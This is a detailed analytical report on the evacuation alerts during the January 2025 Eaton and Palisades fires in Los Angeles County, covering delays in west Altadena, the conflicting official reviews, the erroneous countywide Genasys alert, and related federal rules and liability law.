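West Altadena was in danger for longer than the reviewers' arrival times for the main front suggest. The first confirmed house fire west of Lake Avenue came 4 hours and 18 minutes before the front reached that area. In Paradise, the first spot fire in town came 41 minutes before the front. An evacuation order can therefore go out well before the front arrives but hours after houses start to burn.

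### Where the time went

Officials took 150 minutes to order people out after the first confirmed house fire west of Lake Avenue.

| Period | Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:55 to 2:18 a.m. | 83 | Reports of fire in the west came in, but commanders did not expand the evacuation |
| 2:18 to about 3:00 a.m. | 42 | The command post assessed the threat and chose zones |
| About 3:00 to 3:25 a.m. | 25 | Emergency managers prepared and sent the alert |

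The list of zones reached the emergency operations center 42 minutes after the radio report, and sending the alert took another 25 minutes, for a total of 67. The McChrystal Group, the county's first reviewer, found that relaying an alert during the Palisades fire took a similar 20 to 30 minutes.

Citygate does not explain those 42 minutes. It says a chief officer at the command post immediately recognized that more evacuations were needed and worked directly with the emergency management representative there. They had to choose 13 zones for orders and six more, in La Cañada Flintridge, for warnings. Staff were also still keeping lists by hand. Earlier that night, the representative's phone messages included a picture of a paper pad listing the zones to evacuate.

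An opinion article in Government Technology calls this process "primitive" and says it added at least 30 minutes to every alert. The number of alerts made the problem worse. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) counted 158 evacuation notifications for the Eaton fire and 51 for the Palisades fire. The county's emergency management office had 37 full-time employees.

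Better software could have shortened the last 25 minutes and perhaps some of the 42. If choosing the zones had taken five minutes and sending the alert had been instant, the order would have gone out at 2:23 a.m., about an hour earlier than it did. That would still have been 88 minutes after the first confirmed house fire, because the largest delay came before anyone in command decided that the west was in danger.

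Between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m., the emergency management office received no instruction to send an evacuation alert for the Eaton fire, according to the extract from McChrystal's review that Los Angeles County published. The fire department believed that every area at risk had already received one.

### The disputed call before midnight

McChrystal's September 2025 review reported that fire department staff in the field recalled making a suggestion shortly before midnight to evacuate a much larger area. Because of the wind, they wanted orders for the Altadena foothills as far west as La Cañada. Staff at the command post did not recall the suggestion. If the field staff remembered correctly, commanders had the right advice more than three hours before they acted on it. PBS SoCal's *After action report finds outdated unclear and contradictory alerts* described an hours-long delay between the suggestion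 and the alerts.

The county fire chief, Anthony Marrone, then started another investigation, according to ABC7's *Independent report finds evacuation orders were not delayed during Eaton Fire* (2026). The county hired Citygate through its lawyers in January 2026. Citygate interviewed 14 people and checked phone records, dispatch logs and alert records.

Citygate traced the suggestion to a six-minute call at 11:24 p.m. between the incident commander and the operations chief, who directed crews in the field. At 11:30 the operations chief texted the codes for two zones in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire, and wrote, "Add those zones." The commander replied that they were "in the queue" at the emergency management office. At 11:32 the operations chief added, "All along the foothill." Citygate concluded that the exchange was about Sierra Madre and that it could not verify any request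 to evacuate west Altadena.

The texts are strong evidence of what the operations chief wanted done first, but weaker evidence of everything the two officers discussed, because nobody has produced a recording of the call. Citygate argues that an officer who had asked for a western evacuation would have followed up when no order appeared, and it lists five later calls between the two. But a phone log doesn't record what they said, and both officers were handling a growing number of emergencies.

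McChrystal Group interviewed someone again and published *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026). The amendment keeps the field officer's recollection but adds that the texts "do not confirm" a discussion of Altadena or La Cañada. McChrystal Group did not change any of its findings or recommendations. The claim of an early warning therefore rests on a recollection that the surviving messages neither support nor disprove.

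The texts also show that the two officers in charge did not know which zones were under an order, much like the commander in Paradise. The county ordered both Sierra Madre zones to evacuate at 11:08, but the operations chief asked for those orders 22 minutes later, and the commander apparently thought they were still waiting to go out. The officers did have a digital zone map. A photograph shows the Genasys zones on the operations chief's phone at 11:29.

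### What commanders could have known about the west

Citygate says commanders learned at about 2:18 a.m. that the fire had spread into northwestern Altadena, but its timeline includes several earlier reports from west of Lake Avenue. At 11:40 p.m. someone asked deputies to evacuate a home on Glenrose Avenue, and at 11:49 a fire department battalion chief reported a building on fire nearby. Someone reported burning bushes at 12:35 a.m. A deputy reported a burning house at 12:55, and a radio message about a fire on the same street followed at 12:57. By about 1:00, deputies had begun evacuating people west of Lake Avenue.

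The sheriff's department was part of the unified command. Its deputies were treating part of west Altadena as an evacuation area more than two hours before the official order, but the county did not alert everyone else there.

Citygate offers a reasonable defense. Many of the early fires probably came from fallen power lines or branches, so they did not show that the main fire was moving west. Between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m., crews were dealing with about 30 separate building fires. At 12:54 a.m., someone in the field had also urged the operations chief to keep sending crews east. Two minutes later, the chief stopped near the mouth of Eaton Canyon, where smoke limited the view to perhaps 50 to 75 yards. The main fire was on a ridge 1,200 feet above.

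People called 911 about fire west of Lake Avenue as early as 10:50 p.m., but McChrystal cautions that none of the locations reported before 12:55 a.m. appears in the state's records of damaged buildings. Some callers may have seen burning vegetation or misjudged where the flames were.

Gusts in Altadena reached 65 mph, so a house fire started by a power line could spread through a neighborhood just as one started by embers could. No single fire report proved that west Altadena needed to evacuate. Plotting several on one map might have shown commanders that the danger had crossed Lake Avenue, but the officers receiving the reports were also trying to find an engine for each fire.

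For future extreme fires, Citygate recommends assigning a specialist to intelligence from the start. That officer would have no part in running the response and would advise the commander on whether the strategy was still working. This is a sensible way to help prevent the loss of oversight that Klein and his colleagues saw in one fire commander decades earlier.

Commanders did consider a threat farther west. At about midnight, a security supervisor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a space research center near La Cañada Flintridge, came to the command post and warned that a fire in any of four buildings could be catastrophic. Commanders gave the warning significant attention for about two hours, until they decided the buildings were not in immediate danger.

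A fire spreading west from Eaton Canyon would have to pass through west Altadena or the mountains above it to reach the laboratory. If commanders thought the fire could get that far, they had a reason to warn the people in between. They may have focused on the laboratory because the consequences of a fire there seemed severe, not because one seemed likely. The same reasoning supports warning neighborhoods where most people were probably asleep.

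### Satellite maps that did not reach the command post

Some information about the fire's westward movement existed at the time. FireGuard, the military program that maps fires from satellites and drones, recorded a large westward movement between 9:08 and 9:52 p.m. At 1:07 a.m. it showed the fire burning most intensely on the ridge above Rubio Canyon, and by 1:34 the fire was moving down into the canyon.

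Citygate used these maps to reconstruct the night and found that commanders did not have them, but it did not explain why. Commanders also did not receive weather station data, including readings of the wind shift in Rubio Canyon.

The FireGuard images came roughly every 15 to 45 minutes. Even if the 9:52 p.m. image had taken 45 minutes to arrive, commanders would have seen by 10:37 that the fire was spreading west above Altadena, more than two hours before the first confirmed house fire west of Lake Avenue. With the same delay, the 1:07 a.m. image would have arrived at 1:52, which was 26 minutes before the radio report that changed their minds.

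It is less clear whether anyone would have acted on the earlier image, because the fire was still on the mountain and houses were burning in the east. But the image would have corrected the belief, encouraged by the 1993 comparison and crews' reports, that the fire was moving only east.

Citygate's account implies that the Eaton commanders had no spread forecast during the critical hours. Technosylva's software had given the fire its top score for difficulty, but WIFIRE did not run its first five-day forecast until January 8.

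### Would a rough forecast have justified a warning?

Citygate claims that a spread model would not have been effective even if commanders had had one. Aircraft could not check the fire's real position, and the models do not work in built-up areas.

Those are good reasons to distrust a detailed forecast. A model could not have predicted which streets would burn or that the front would cross Lake Avenue at about 5 a.m. Its early forecasts might even have misled commanders. The wind higher up came from the north-northeast, which would normally push a fire south-southwest, but the fire first ran east and southeast. An officer who saw a forecast miss that first run might have ignored the next forecast.

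To justify a warning, though, commanders only needed to know whether the fire could plausibly reach the edge of west Altadena overnight. Most of the fire's path there lay across vegetated mountain slopes, where the models do work. FireGuard could also have supplied the fire's approximate position, since California's prediction software already uses FireGuard's fire outlines to update simulations.

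Commanders could have made a rough estimate without any software. If they cannot see a fire, they can assume that its edge keeps moving toward a neighborhood from the last place anyone saw it. The time until embers could reach the neighborhood is

t = (D − S) ÷ v,

where D is the distance from the last known edge, S is how far embers might travel ahead of the fire and v is an assumed speed.

If the fire's western edge was 3 km from Lake Avenue when the helicopter coordinator returned to base at 7:18 p.m., it had to advance 1.4 km to come within one mile (1.6 km) of the avenue, the distance Citygate's map uses for probable embers. That would take 84 minutes at 1 km/h and 168 minutes at 0.5 km/h. Embers could therefore have begun to threaten Lake Avenue between 8:42 and 10:06 p.m., about three to four hours before the first confirmed house fire on the western side.

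The distance and speeds are illustrative, and it is easy to choose pessimistic values for a fire known to have spread west. But both speeds are slow for a fire in such a wind. The calculation also gives a more cautious result as time passes, which is appropriate because commanders who have not seen a fire's western edge for three hours have less reason to believe it is still far away.

A warning would have been worthwhile even if the fire was unlikely to arrive. If it led 10,000 people to spend one night elsewhere, and a day away from home is a tenth as bad as losing a day of life, as in the Yellowknife example, the total harm would be equivalent to losing about 2.7 years of life. If the fire arrived and the warning saved five people with 15 years left to live, it would save 75 years of life. The warning would therefore be justified if the chance of the fire arriving was above about 4%.

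By mid-evening the chance was probably higher. The fire was burning unseen in the mountains beside the town, in wind that many firefighters later called the worst of their careers.

The main objection is that the same calculation would justify warnings all around the fire. Some of the people who left would have joined the traffic from areas in more immediate danger, and moving hospital patients at night is also risky. Citygate reports considerable discussion between commanders and some eastern cities about how many people to displace. These objections apply more strongly to a mandatory order than to a warning, because most people under a warning only need to get ready.

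Citygate's claim therefore holds for precise predictions but not for the decision to warn. Citygate itself recommends that the county develop other sources of intelligence to use in extreme fires when its usual technology fails.

### Deaths where the alerts came late

The California State Auditor reported on December 1, 2026, that one evacuation zone never received a Wireless Emergency Alert during the Eaton fire. Nine groups of zones received one only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. All 19 deaths occurred in those nine groups, according to MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). The auditors did not establish that late or missing alerts caused or contributed to any death.

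The strength of this pattern as evidence depends on what share of the people in danger lived in those nine groups. If 90% of them did, and lateness made no difference, the chance of all 19 deaths occurring there would be about 14%. If 75% did, the chance would be about 0.4%. These figures assume that the deaths were independent of one another, which is not quite true of people who died in the same home.

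Even the lower figure would not prove that late alerts caused the deaths. An unusually fast fire is more likely both to arrive before an alert and to trap people who receive one. Investigators could learn more by comparing places where the fire moved at similar speeds but the alerts came at different times. They would also need to know whether each victim had a working phone, was awake and could leave without help.

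Many of the victims probably needed more time to evacuate than their neighbors. The auditors found that most of the 31 people who died in the Eaton and Palisades fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities. Deputies and firefighters began evacuating one retirement community in Altadena at 4:00 a.m. and took several hours, because they had to carry some residents down flights of stairs. Residents who have to wait for a relative or a vehicle benefit much more from a warning at 9 p.m. than from an order at 3:25 a.m.

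Residents of west Altadena argue that officials left them unprotected when flames and 911 calls already showed the danger. Pasadena Now reports that Assemblymember John Harabedian, who chaired the legislature's audit committee, ordered the state audit in June 2025. Residents' anger also led to the lawsuits and a state civil rights inquiry. Citygate found no sign that race, age or income had influenced the evacuation decisions. That finding concerns commanders' intentions and doesn't explain why the west waited eight hours longer than the east.

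McChrystal found that the phrase "the fire is moving east" spread on social media and made some people west of Lake Avenue less willing to leave. Residents had little reason to doubt the posts because they had received no warning, areas west of Eaton Canyon had not burned since the 1930s, and the state's hazard maps had not classed Altadena as high-hazard.

Alerts also failed in the Palisades fire. The auditors found that three zones received no Wireless Emergency Alert for their evacuation orders, and five others received one only when the fire was within half a mile. Seven people died in those eight zones. McChrystal nevertheless judged that agencies and residents had prepared and worked together much better in the Palisades area than in the Eaton fire area. Some of the county's evacuation alerts required people to follow a link for complete information, according to public radio station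 WBHM.

### A system built for smaller fires

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a broader investigation from the Fire Safety Research Institute, a nonprofit research group. Its *Southern California Fires Incident Analysis Report*, published on October 2, 2026, is more than 700 pages long. The researchers interviewed nearly 300 people from 22 agencies and spoke with about 200 residents (Becker, 2026, *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*).

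Researchers concluded that the fires had exposed weaknesses throughout a system not designed for a wind-driven fire spreading from building to building. Firehouse's *Chaos, Missteps, Command Snafus at Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that poor communication made evacuations, rescues and firefighting harder. The researchers warned that small improvements to individual programs would not be enough.

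State investigators also found a missed chance to prevent the Palisades fire. Los Angeles city firefighters had contained a smaller fire on January 1, but it kept burning underground and flared up on January 7. The investigators found no evidence that crews had returned to check for hot spots before the forecast wind arrived, according to MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026). They recommended that the department encourage firefighters to report concerns about hot spots and that commanders resolve those concerns before crews leave.

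The finding that no single failure explains the disaster is convincing for fires of this size, but some decisions may still have been avoidable. Extreme wind can explain why Altadena burned, but some people heard about the fire late because procedures were unclear. The researchers acknowledged that some agencies gave incomplete information and that some records were sparse, which limited parts of their analysis.

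### Where the reviews conflict

The reviewers used different standards, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Citygate judged commanders by what they knew and concluded that they did not fail to request the western evacuation orders sooner. The auditors measured how close the fire was and found that alerts came late.

| Question | Findings | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone suggest evacuating the west before midnight? | McChrystal keeps one recollection that they did; Citygate finds that the exchange concerned Sierra Madre | Yes, and the messages do not settle it |
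| Did the orders come too late? | Citygate finds no failure by commanders; the auditors found fire close by or already present | Mostly no, because they used different tests |
| When did conditions turn against the west? | McChrystal emphasizes a sudden shift at about 3:00 a.m.; Citygate records the wind lining up with Rubio Canyon from 11:20 p.m. | Yes, in emphasis, and it affects how predictable the danger was |
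| Was there one cause? | McChrystal and the Fire Safety Research Institute both found several weaknesses | No |

Citygate and the auditors can both be right, because the main front was still about two blocks east of Lake Avenue at 3:53 a.m. The 3:25 order went out before the front crossed the avenue, as Citygate found, but the zones beside the avenue were already well within the auditors' half-mile limit.

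Citygate concludes that commanders acted promptly after 2:18 a.m. and could not reasonably have requested the evacuation orders for west Altadena sooner. Its own timeline weakens the second conclusion, because it shows several reports from the west in the two and a half hours before 2:18. A fairer judgment is that commanders lacked proof that the main fire was heading west but had enough information to issue a warning.

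Citygate's independence is also limited. The fire department started the review of its own decisions, and the county's lawyers directed the work. The lawyers reserved the right to keep the underlying material confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check the interviews. McChrystal also worked for the county through its lawyers, and it stated that its review was not an investigation or a determination of legal liability. The phone messages and alert times are stronger evidence than either firm's overall conclusions.

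Thomas Cova, the geographer who helped develop trigger boundaries, thought McChrystal was right to stress the dire conditions. But according to FireRescue1, he said the conditions did not excuse unclear policies or poor training, and that the review had not explained what delayed the west Altadena alerts. Citygate has since filled in much of the timeline. The 42 minutes at the command post and the lack of a warning after the first reports from the west still need a better explanation.

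### What the county has changed

The most important reform is the county fire department's new rule of putting neighboring zones under a warning when it orders a zone to evacuate. Nicchitta reported the change in August 2026. In January 2025 commanders issued these warnings only occasionally.

Under the new rule, the zones just across Lake Avenue would have received a warning by 9:00 p.m., when commanders ordered the Mount Lowe zone on the eastern side to evacuate. That is nearly four hours before the first confirmed house fire in the west and almost six and a half hours before the actual evacuation order there. The warning would not have depended on anyone remembering a phone call, and it would have given people reason to doubt that the danger stopped at Lake Avenue. The rule would not have covered zones farther west, because they did not border a zone under an evacuation order.

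The rule will produce more unnecessary warnings. In the earlier example of a town divided into zones of one square kilometer, ordering the eastern 8,000 people to evacuate would put another 4,000 under a warning. That seems acceptable in a fast fire, as long as officials lift warnings promptly when the danger passes.

Commanders should also have better information during the next fire. The fire department has added FireGuard maps and Genasys zones to Tablet Command, the software its officers use to manage incidents. Chief officers have satellite radios, and the software can store data for use offline. The department is also testing OroraTech, a service that uses artificial intelligence to analyze images from more than 25 satellites.

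These tools would have addressed a weakness in the response on January 7, when FireGuard maps existed but did not reach the commanders. The tools will help only if someone has time to look at them. The county's August progress report lists more mapping tools and training for chief officers in using aerial intelligence, but it does not mention a dedicated intelligence specialist like the one Citygate recommended that May.

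Training has expanded too. Emergency management duty officers now practice sending alerts every month. The sheriff's department trained available staff at 23 patrol stations between November 2025 and January 2026 and added the course to its academy. In June 2026, all county fire chief officers took mandatory wildfire training that emphasized evacuations.

The emergency management office plans to grow from 37 positions to 120 by the 2028–29 budget year. The first 44 new positions are in the 2026–27 budget, but the county was still recruiting for them in August. More staff could relay alerts faster, especially when two large fires burn at once. The county also plans to let its representative at the command post start zone changes directly in the Genasys map while the emergency operations center prepares the public message, which would remove one of the handovers.

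Nineteen months after the fire, the county's revised evacuation procedures were still a draft awaiting approval from department heads. The fire department did not expect its new dispatch system until 2028, and the sheriff's department was still testing its own at one station. Until the two systems can exchange data, a deputy's report of a burning house may still have to reach fire commanders by radio or phone.

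## The false evacuation alerts of January 2025

On January 9, 2025, two days after the Eaton fire started, Los Angeles County sent nearly 10 million people an evacuation warning for the Kenneth fire, which had broken out that afternoon at the western end of the San Fernando Valley. The county had meant to warn only Calabasas, Agoura Hills and the Los Angeles neighborhood of West Hills, according to its report *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025). Copies of the warning kept reaching phones across the county that evening and the next day.

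### How the target area disappeared

Staff at the emergency operations center prepared the message in Genasys ALERT and chose the right area. Their screen showed nothing unusual, and they sent the alert at 3:56 p.m. But the polygon, the outline of the area to be warned, never reached the part of IPAWS that handles phone alerts. The software displayed no warning that the polygon was missing, and the message went to the whole county. This account comes from *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), in which the office of Garcia, a Democrat from Long Beach, summarizes his investigation.

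Staff canceled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later. The cancellation probably kept few people from receiving the alert. If carriers still followed the practices they had described to regulators in 2021, AT&T had already broadcast the alert three times by the time staff canceled it, Verizon twice and T-Mobile once.

Genasys's explanation changed. In January 2025 it told customers that it had traced the problem to version 2 of the software's user interface, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Robert Garcia. Its chief executive, Richard Danforth, later told shareholders that the company had never managed to reproduce the error. "Is it our software? I don't know," he said, according to Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says*. After Garcia's report came out in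 May, Genasys said that "this wasn't a software failure" and that a local network disruption had interfered with the transfer to IPAWS.

Both explanations could be partly right. A poor connection may have lost the polygon, but the software still allowed the message to go out without it. Danforth himself said the system "defaulted" to the whole county. Networks often fail in disasters, so emergency software should treat a missing target area as an error.

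Garcia's report suggested that the McChrystal Group examine the network explanation. The firm's review of the fires, published that September, did not mention the false alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One county official said the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires, and the county's press office said Garcia's report had already dealt with the incident. The network disruption therefore remains the supplier's explanation for a fault in its own product.

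### A message for "your area"

The warning gave no place name, fire name or time. It said that an evacuation warning "has been issued for your area" and told people to be ready to leave, gather their families, pets and supplies, and check the news and the county's alert website. Someone in Long Beach, more than 35 miles from any active fire, could not tell from the message that it was meant for Calabasas, and had good reason to take it seriously because two destructive fires were still burning.

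A more specific message would have fit within the 360 characters available on newer phones. The original used about 318, and replacing "your area" with "Calabasas/Agoura Hills/West Hills" and including the date and time would have added 38. The alert would still have reached the wrong phones, but most recipients could have seen at once that it didn't apply to them.

Many people could not open the website, probably because so many tried at once, according to Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic*. If 5% of 10 million recipients had opened the page within five minutes, it would have received nearly 1,700 visits a second. Those who reached the site still had to open an interactive map and zoom in to find their neighborhood.

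The correction began "Disregard last EVACUATION WARNING" and said the warning was for the "Kenneth Fire Only," according to Yan in *A ‘dangerously unacceptable breakdown’ led to errant or delayed evacuation warnings*. People near the Palisades and Eaton fires could have thought it canceled a genuine warning they had received earlier. People also might not have known the name of a fire that had started only that afternoon. A safer correction would have named the places still under a warning and told everyone else that the 3:56 p.m. message was a mistake.

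### Why the alerts kept coming back

The warning began repeating on the evening of January 9, according to Campus Safety. Before dawn on January 10, about 12 hours after the first alert, phones sounded again with the same message. One resident received it twice, 34 minutes apart. By then officials had lifted all the Kenneth fire warnings, but the message had no time on it, so people could not tell that it was old. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro, writing that month, cite reports of 11 repeats.

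County staff were confused too. "We didn't send anything out. Promise," one coordinator texted a colleague that day. An email to a general mailbox at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone carriers, said the county had no active alerts and had failed to stop the repeats. These messages are among more than 200 pages of records that the county released to ABC News. Kofsky (2025) describes the records in *As Eaton blaze burned in January, officials were just as confused*.

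The official explanations differed:

| Source | Explanation for the repeats |
|---|---|
| County, January 2025 | Cell towers that had gone offline released stored alerts when they came back |
| County, April 2025, citing early information from federal agencies | Equipment regaining power, with old messages possibly stored in its control software |
| Garcia's report, May 2025 | Network overload, a lack of unique message identifiers and long alert durations, but not downed towers |
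| FCC, June 2026 | Mismatched message numbers, as a "potential source" of some repeats |

The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) gives the most specific explanation for the repeated alerts. A phone is supposed to suppress copies of an alert it has already shown. But each carrier numbers alerts in its own way, so a phone that switches to another carrier's network can show a copy as a new alert. One carrier, which the FCC did not name, uses different numbers on its older and newer networks, so a phone that moved from 5G to 4G could show the same alert twice without changing carriers.

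This explains why a phone might show an alert again, but not why a network was still broadcasting it half a day after the county canceled it. Some equipment must have kept the message or missed the cancellation. So the county may be partly right that networks had stored old alerts, even though Garcia's investigators rejected its claim about damaged towers. Los Angeles County also found that the repeats included alerts from other agencies, which suggests a problem in the phone networks rather than in Genasys's software.

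The pre-dawn repeats in Los Angeles don't fit another known fault, because they came only about 12 hours after the original alert. The FCC has found that phones can lose their record of an alert after 24 hours, then display it again if the network is still sending it, as happened in Kansas earlier the same week.

### Signs of trouble two days earlier

The released emails show that staff had trouble targeting alerts from the first day of the fires. On January 7 a county official, Bennett Cummings, told Genasys that he had selected several zones but the alert was going to only one of them. He had to send a separate alert for each zone. A Genasys employee replied that the alert feeds appeared to show the right area. But the next day another employee wrote that the company had found "an underlying issue" that needed more investigation.

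It is unclear whether this was the same fault as on January 9. If Cummings was right, this one was potentially more dangerous, because people in the path of a fire could have missed an alert that staff believed they had sent. Cummings noticed the problem by checking a public feed of outgoing alerts. On January 9, the same check could have revealed the mistake only after the alert had gone out.

The county had been using the software for only a month. It sent its first test alert on November 18, 2024, and its first real alert on December 9. Riverside County, by contrast, ran Genasys alongside its old system for about a year, sending real alerts through the old system and simulating them in the new one. During Monterey County's long trial, staff found a fault that stopped them from sending any alert, according to Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?*.

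The official who sent every county alert on the first night of the January fires had never used the software in an emergency. The firm McChrystal found a clear gap in the handover from the old system but said it did not appear to have caused significant problems. That conclusion is weakened because the firm's review left out the false alert.

A longer trial might not have revealed the January 9 fault, since even Genasys could not reproduce it. Staff could learn more by deliberately breaking the connection while sending a practice alert. If the message still went out, they would know that the software could send an alert without its target area.

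### Safeguards that would have caught the fault

Ordinary failures in data transfer and interface design caused the false alert, and routine checks could have prevented it. Fire prediction and machine learning were not involved. CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles* described a Genasys "algorithm" that draws the areas for alerts, but that software helps planners draw zones before a fire. On January 9, people chose the alert area themselves, and their choice was correct.

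Genasys said its new safeguards went live within 48 hours. The software now warns the sender when an alert has no specific target area and will go to the whole county. It also checks that the area matches across channels, such as phone alerts and emails. The county has added the date and time to its message templates.

The members of Congress who wrote to Genasys asked whether a second person had to review alerts. That protects against someone choosing the wrong zones, but it probably would not have helped here, because a second person would have seen the same correct map. The useful checks are those on the data that IPAWS receives:

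| Check | Effect on January 9 |
|---|---|
| Warn before any countywide alert (added) | Would have caught the fault if the sender read the warning |
| Compare the area across channels (added) | Would have caught it, because Genasys says the other channels had the right area |
| Have a second person approve the map | Probably no effect |
| Refuse to send without a polygon | Would have stopped the alert |
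| Show how many people the received alert will reach | Would have made the mistake obvious |

A tired official could click through a general warning about a countywide alert, but would be less likely to miss a final screen showing that an alert meant for 50,000 people would reach 10 million. The software would have to calculate the number of recipients from the area that reached IPAWS, because the area on the sender's map was correct.

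Blocking every alert that lacks a polygon is also risky, because a bad connection could then stop an urgent evacuation order. The software could retry automatically and, if that fails, let the sender choose a countywide alert or ask the state to send the message. A countywide alert that clearly names the place in danger is better than no alert.

Genasys also defended its record in the fires, saying its software had cut the average time between an evacuation request and the alert from 40–60 minutes to six and had likely saved hundreds of lives. But one of its executives told shareholders that alerts took an average of 5½ minutes to reach phones after the county sent them, so the six-minute figure may leave out the time staff spent receiving and preparing the request. McChrystal's much longer figure for the Palisades fire included that time.

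### Did people trust later alerts less?

The county called the false alerts a "serious breach of public trust," and KNX News found broad agreement among elected leaders and emergency managers that the errors had made later alerts less credible. Yan reports that some residents began taking the messages less seriously, but does not say how many. None of these accounts measures whether anyone was slower to leave in a later fire.

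The effect may be limited, because most people had only been told to get ready and learned within half an hour that the message was a mistake. That is far less disruptive than spending several nights away from home because of a fire that never arrives. A technical fault is also weak evidence of whether fire officers can judge danger. But the repeated alerts woke people before dawn, looked exactly like real warnings and continued after the county had apologized.

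People who doubt an alert may still look outside or turn on the news, but those who have switched alerts off may not hear about the danger. The FCC believes duplicate alerts encourage people to opt out of phone alerts. If 3% of the county's 10 million residents opted out, about 600 of every 20,000 people threatened by a later fire would have their phone alerts off.

Researchers could measure this by comparing people who received one false alert with people who received many. The number of alerts depended partly on a person's phone network and not on their attitude to warnings, so the two groups may otherwise have been similar. Researchers should ask people whether they still have alerts switched on and what they did at the next real warning. A general question about trust would be less useful, because people who complain about alerts may still obey them.

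### Federal rules since the alerts

After a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, Congress required FEMA to set minimum standards by December 2020 for agencies that use IPAWS. More than five years after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) said only that FEMA had "taken steps" toward the required annual recertification of users and certification of the software they use.

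Agencies already need FEMA-approved software to send alerts through IPAWS, so approval alone did not prevent the January 9 fault. FEMA's *IPAWS Software Certification Program* (2024) describes a program, then in development, to test outside companies' software for security, reliability and performance. It is unclear whether the tests will cover an alert that loses the polygon marking its target area during transmission. FEMA also runs a laboratory where agencies can practice sending alerts without reaching the public.

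The FCC can do little about the original fault because it regulates carriers, not IPAWS. Its rules already require carriers to send an alert to the whole target area and no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it, with exceptions for older phones and networks. Those rules do not help when the alert specifies the wrong area. Cybersecurity rules the FCC adopted in June 2026 apply to broadcasters and would not have prevented the false alert either.

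The FCC proposed more relevant changes that June. Each phone alert would carry an identifying number that stayed the same on every network, so that phones could recognize copies. The FCC also asked whether carriers should repeat each alert at least once a minute until it expires, which would help people driving into a danger zone. Repeating alerts that often would require the identifying number, because phones would have more chances to show duplicates.

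Garcia's office also wanted the FCC to enforce a December 2026 deadline for carriers to link alerts to a map showing the emergency and the user's location. The map would make a correctly targeted alert much clearer. On January 9, however, there would have been no polygon to display, and the map might have shown the whole county as the danger area.

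## Who is held responsible when a forecast or a warning fails

In June 2026 a Los Angeles judge ruled that Southern California Edison, the power company accused of starting the Eaton fire, could not hold Los Angeles County partly liable for late evacuation alerts. The company could still pursue its claim that the county had let brush grow too thick near where the fire began. In American wildfire litigation, officials are usually immune from lawsuits over bad emergency decisions, but owners of land, power lines or water systems often are not.

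### Why people rarely win money for a late warning

Anyone suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and harmed them as a result. Governments have further protection because people can sue a government only as far as its own laws allow. Legislatures protect "discretionary" decisions, meaning those that call for judgment, because they don't want juries to remake public policy or commanders who have only minutes to act to worry about being sued.

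| Law | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California Government Code § 820.2 | Public employees' discretionary decisions, even bad ones | Careless execution of a decision already made |
| California Government Code § 850.4 | Injuries caused in fighting fires or by the condition of firefighting equipment | Crashes involving fire vehicles |
| California Government Code § 8655 | Discretionary acts and omissions under the Emergency Services Act | Duties that give officials no choice |
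| 28 U.S.C. § 2680(a) | Federal agencies' discretionary decisions, even abuses of discretion | Breaking a specific, mandatory rule |

California courts read section 820.2 fairly narrowly, as protecting basic policy choices more than the way employees carry them out. On its own, it might not protect a dispatcher who forgot to send an alert, but the sections on firefighting and emergencies cover much of what it leaves out. Other parts of the code allow claims over dangerous public property (section 835) and over failures to perform duties required by law (section 815.6).

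Federal judges use a two-part test to decide whether an agency is immune, which the legal research site Midpage traces to Supreme Court decisions of 1988 and 1991. They first ask whether a rule required employees to take a specific action. If it did and the employees disobeyed, the agency has no immunity. If employees had a choice, judges ask whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. If so, the agency is immune even if the employees chose badly.

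Judges often decide whether an agency is immune before the two sides have exchanged documents or questioned witnesses. An agency that wins at that stage may never have to hand over its forecasts.

Causation can also be hard to prove. A victim's family has to show that an earlier warning would probably have saved the victim, who may have had their phone off or been unable to leave without help. Causation also matters in criminal cases like the Greek prosecutions over the Mati fire, because simulations suggest that even an immediate evacuation order would have come too late for some residents.

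### Gatlinburg: when a rule requires a warning

The lawsuits over the Chimney Tops 2 fire test the limits of federal immunity. In November 2016, gusts of up to 87 mph drove the fire from Great Smoky Mountains National Park into Gatlinburg, Tennessee. The city's fire department was getting reports of fires inside Gatlinburg by about 5:45 p.m., and officials ordered the whole area to evacuate. Fourteen people died and 191 were injured, according to Justia's summary of *Abbott v. United States* (2023).

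Victims sued the federal government because the National Park Service had not warned them. At a hearing described in the 2019 ruling *Reed et al v. United States of America*, their lawyers dropped any challenge to how the park had fought the fire. "They have the right to decide to let it burn," one said. The concession was sensible because the law protects the kind of judgment involved in choosing a strategy for a fire.

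In September 2020 the trial judge let the warning claims continue, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents victims. The court later dismissed them because the judge thought the victims had said too little about warnings in the claim forms that people must file with a federal agency before suing it. In August 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the cases. White (2023), in *Abbott, et al. v. United States*, wrote for the court that the forms had given the Interior Department enough information to investigate. The trial judge then had to decide whether the Park Service's publications made warnings mandatory.

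Insurers that had paid for the damage brought a similar case, arguing that the Park Service had broken mandatory rules on managing the fire and warning the public. The State Bar of Michigan's *American Reliable Ins. Co. v. United States* (2024) lists the chain of command and the federal decision support system, WFDSS, among the issues. In June 2024, according to Fire Law Blog's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Trial Court Rulings in 2016 Great Smoky Mountains Fire* (2024), the Sixth Circuit upheld the trial court's rulings, and the claims about managing the fire failed.

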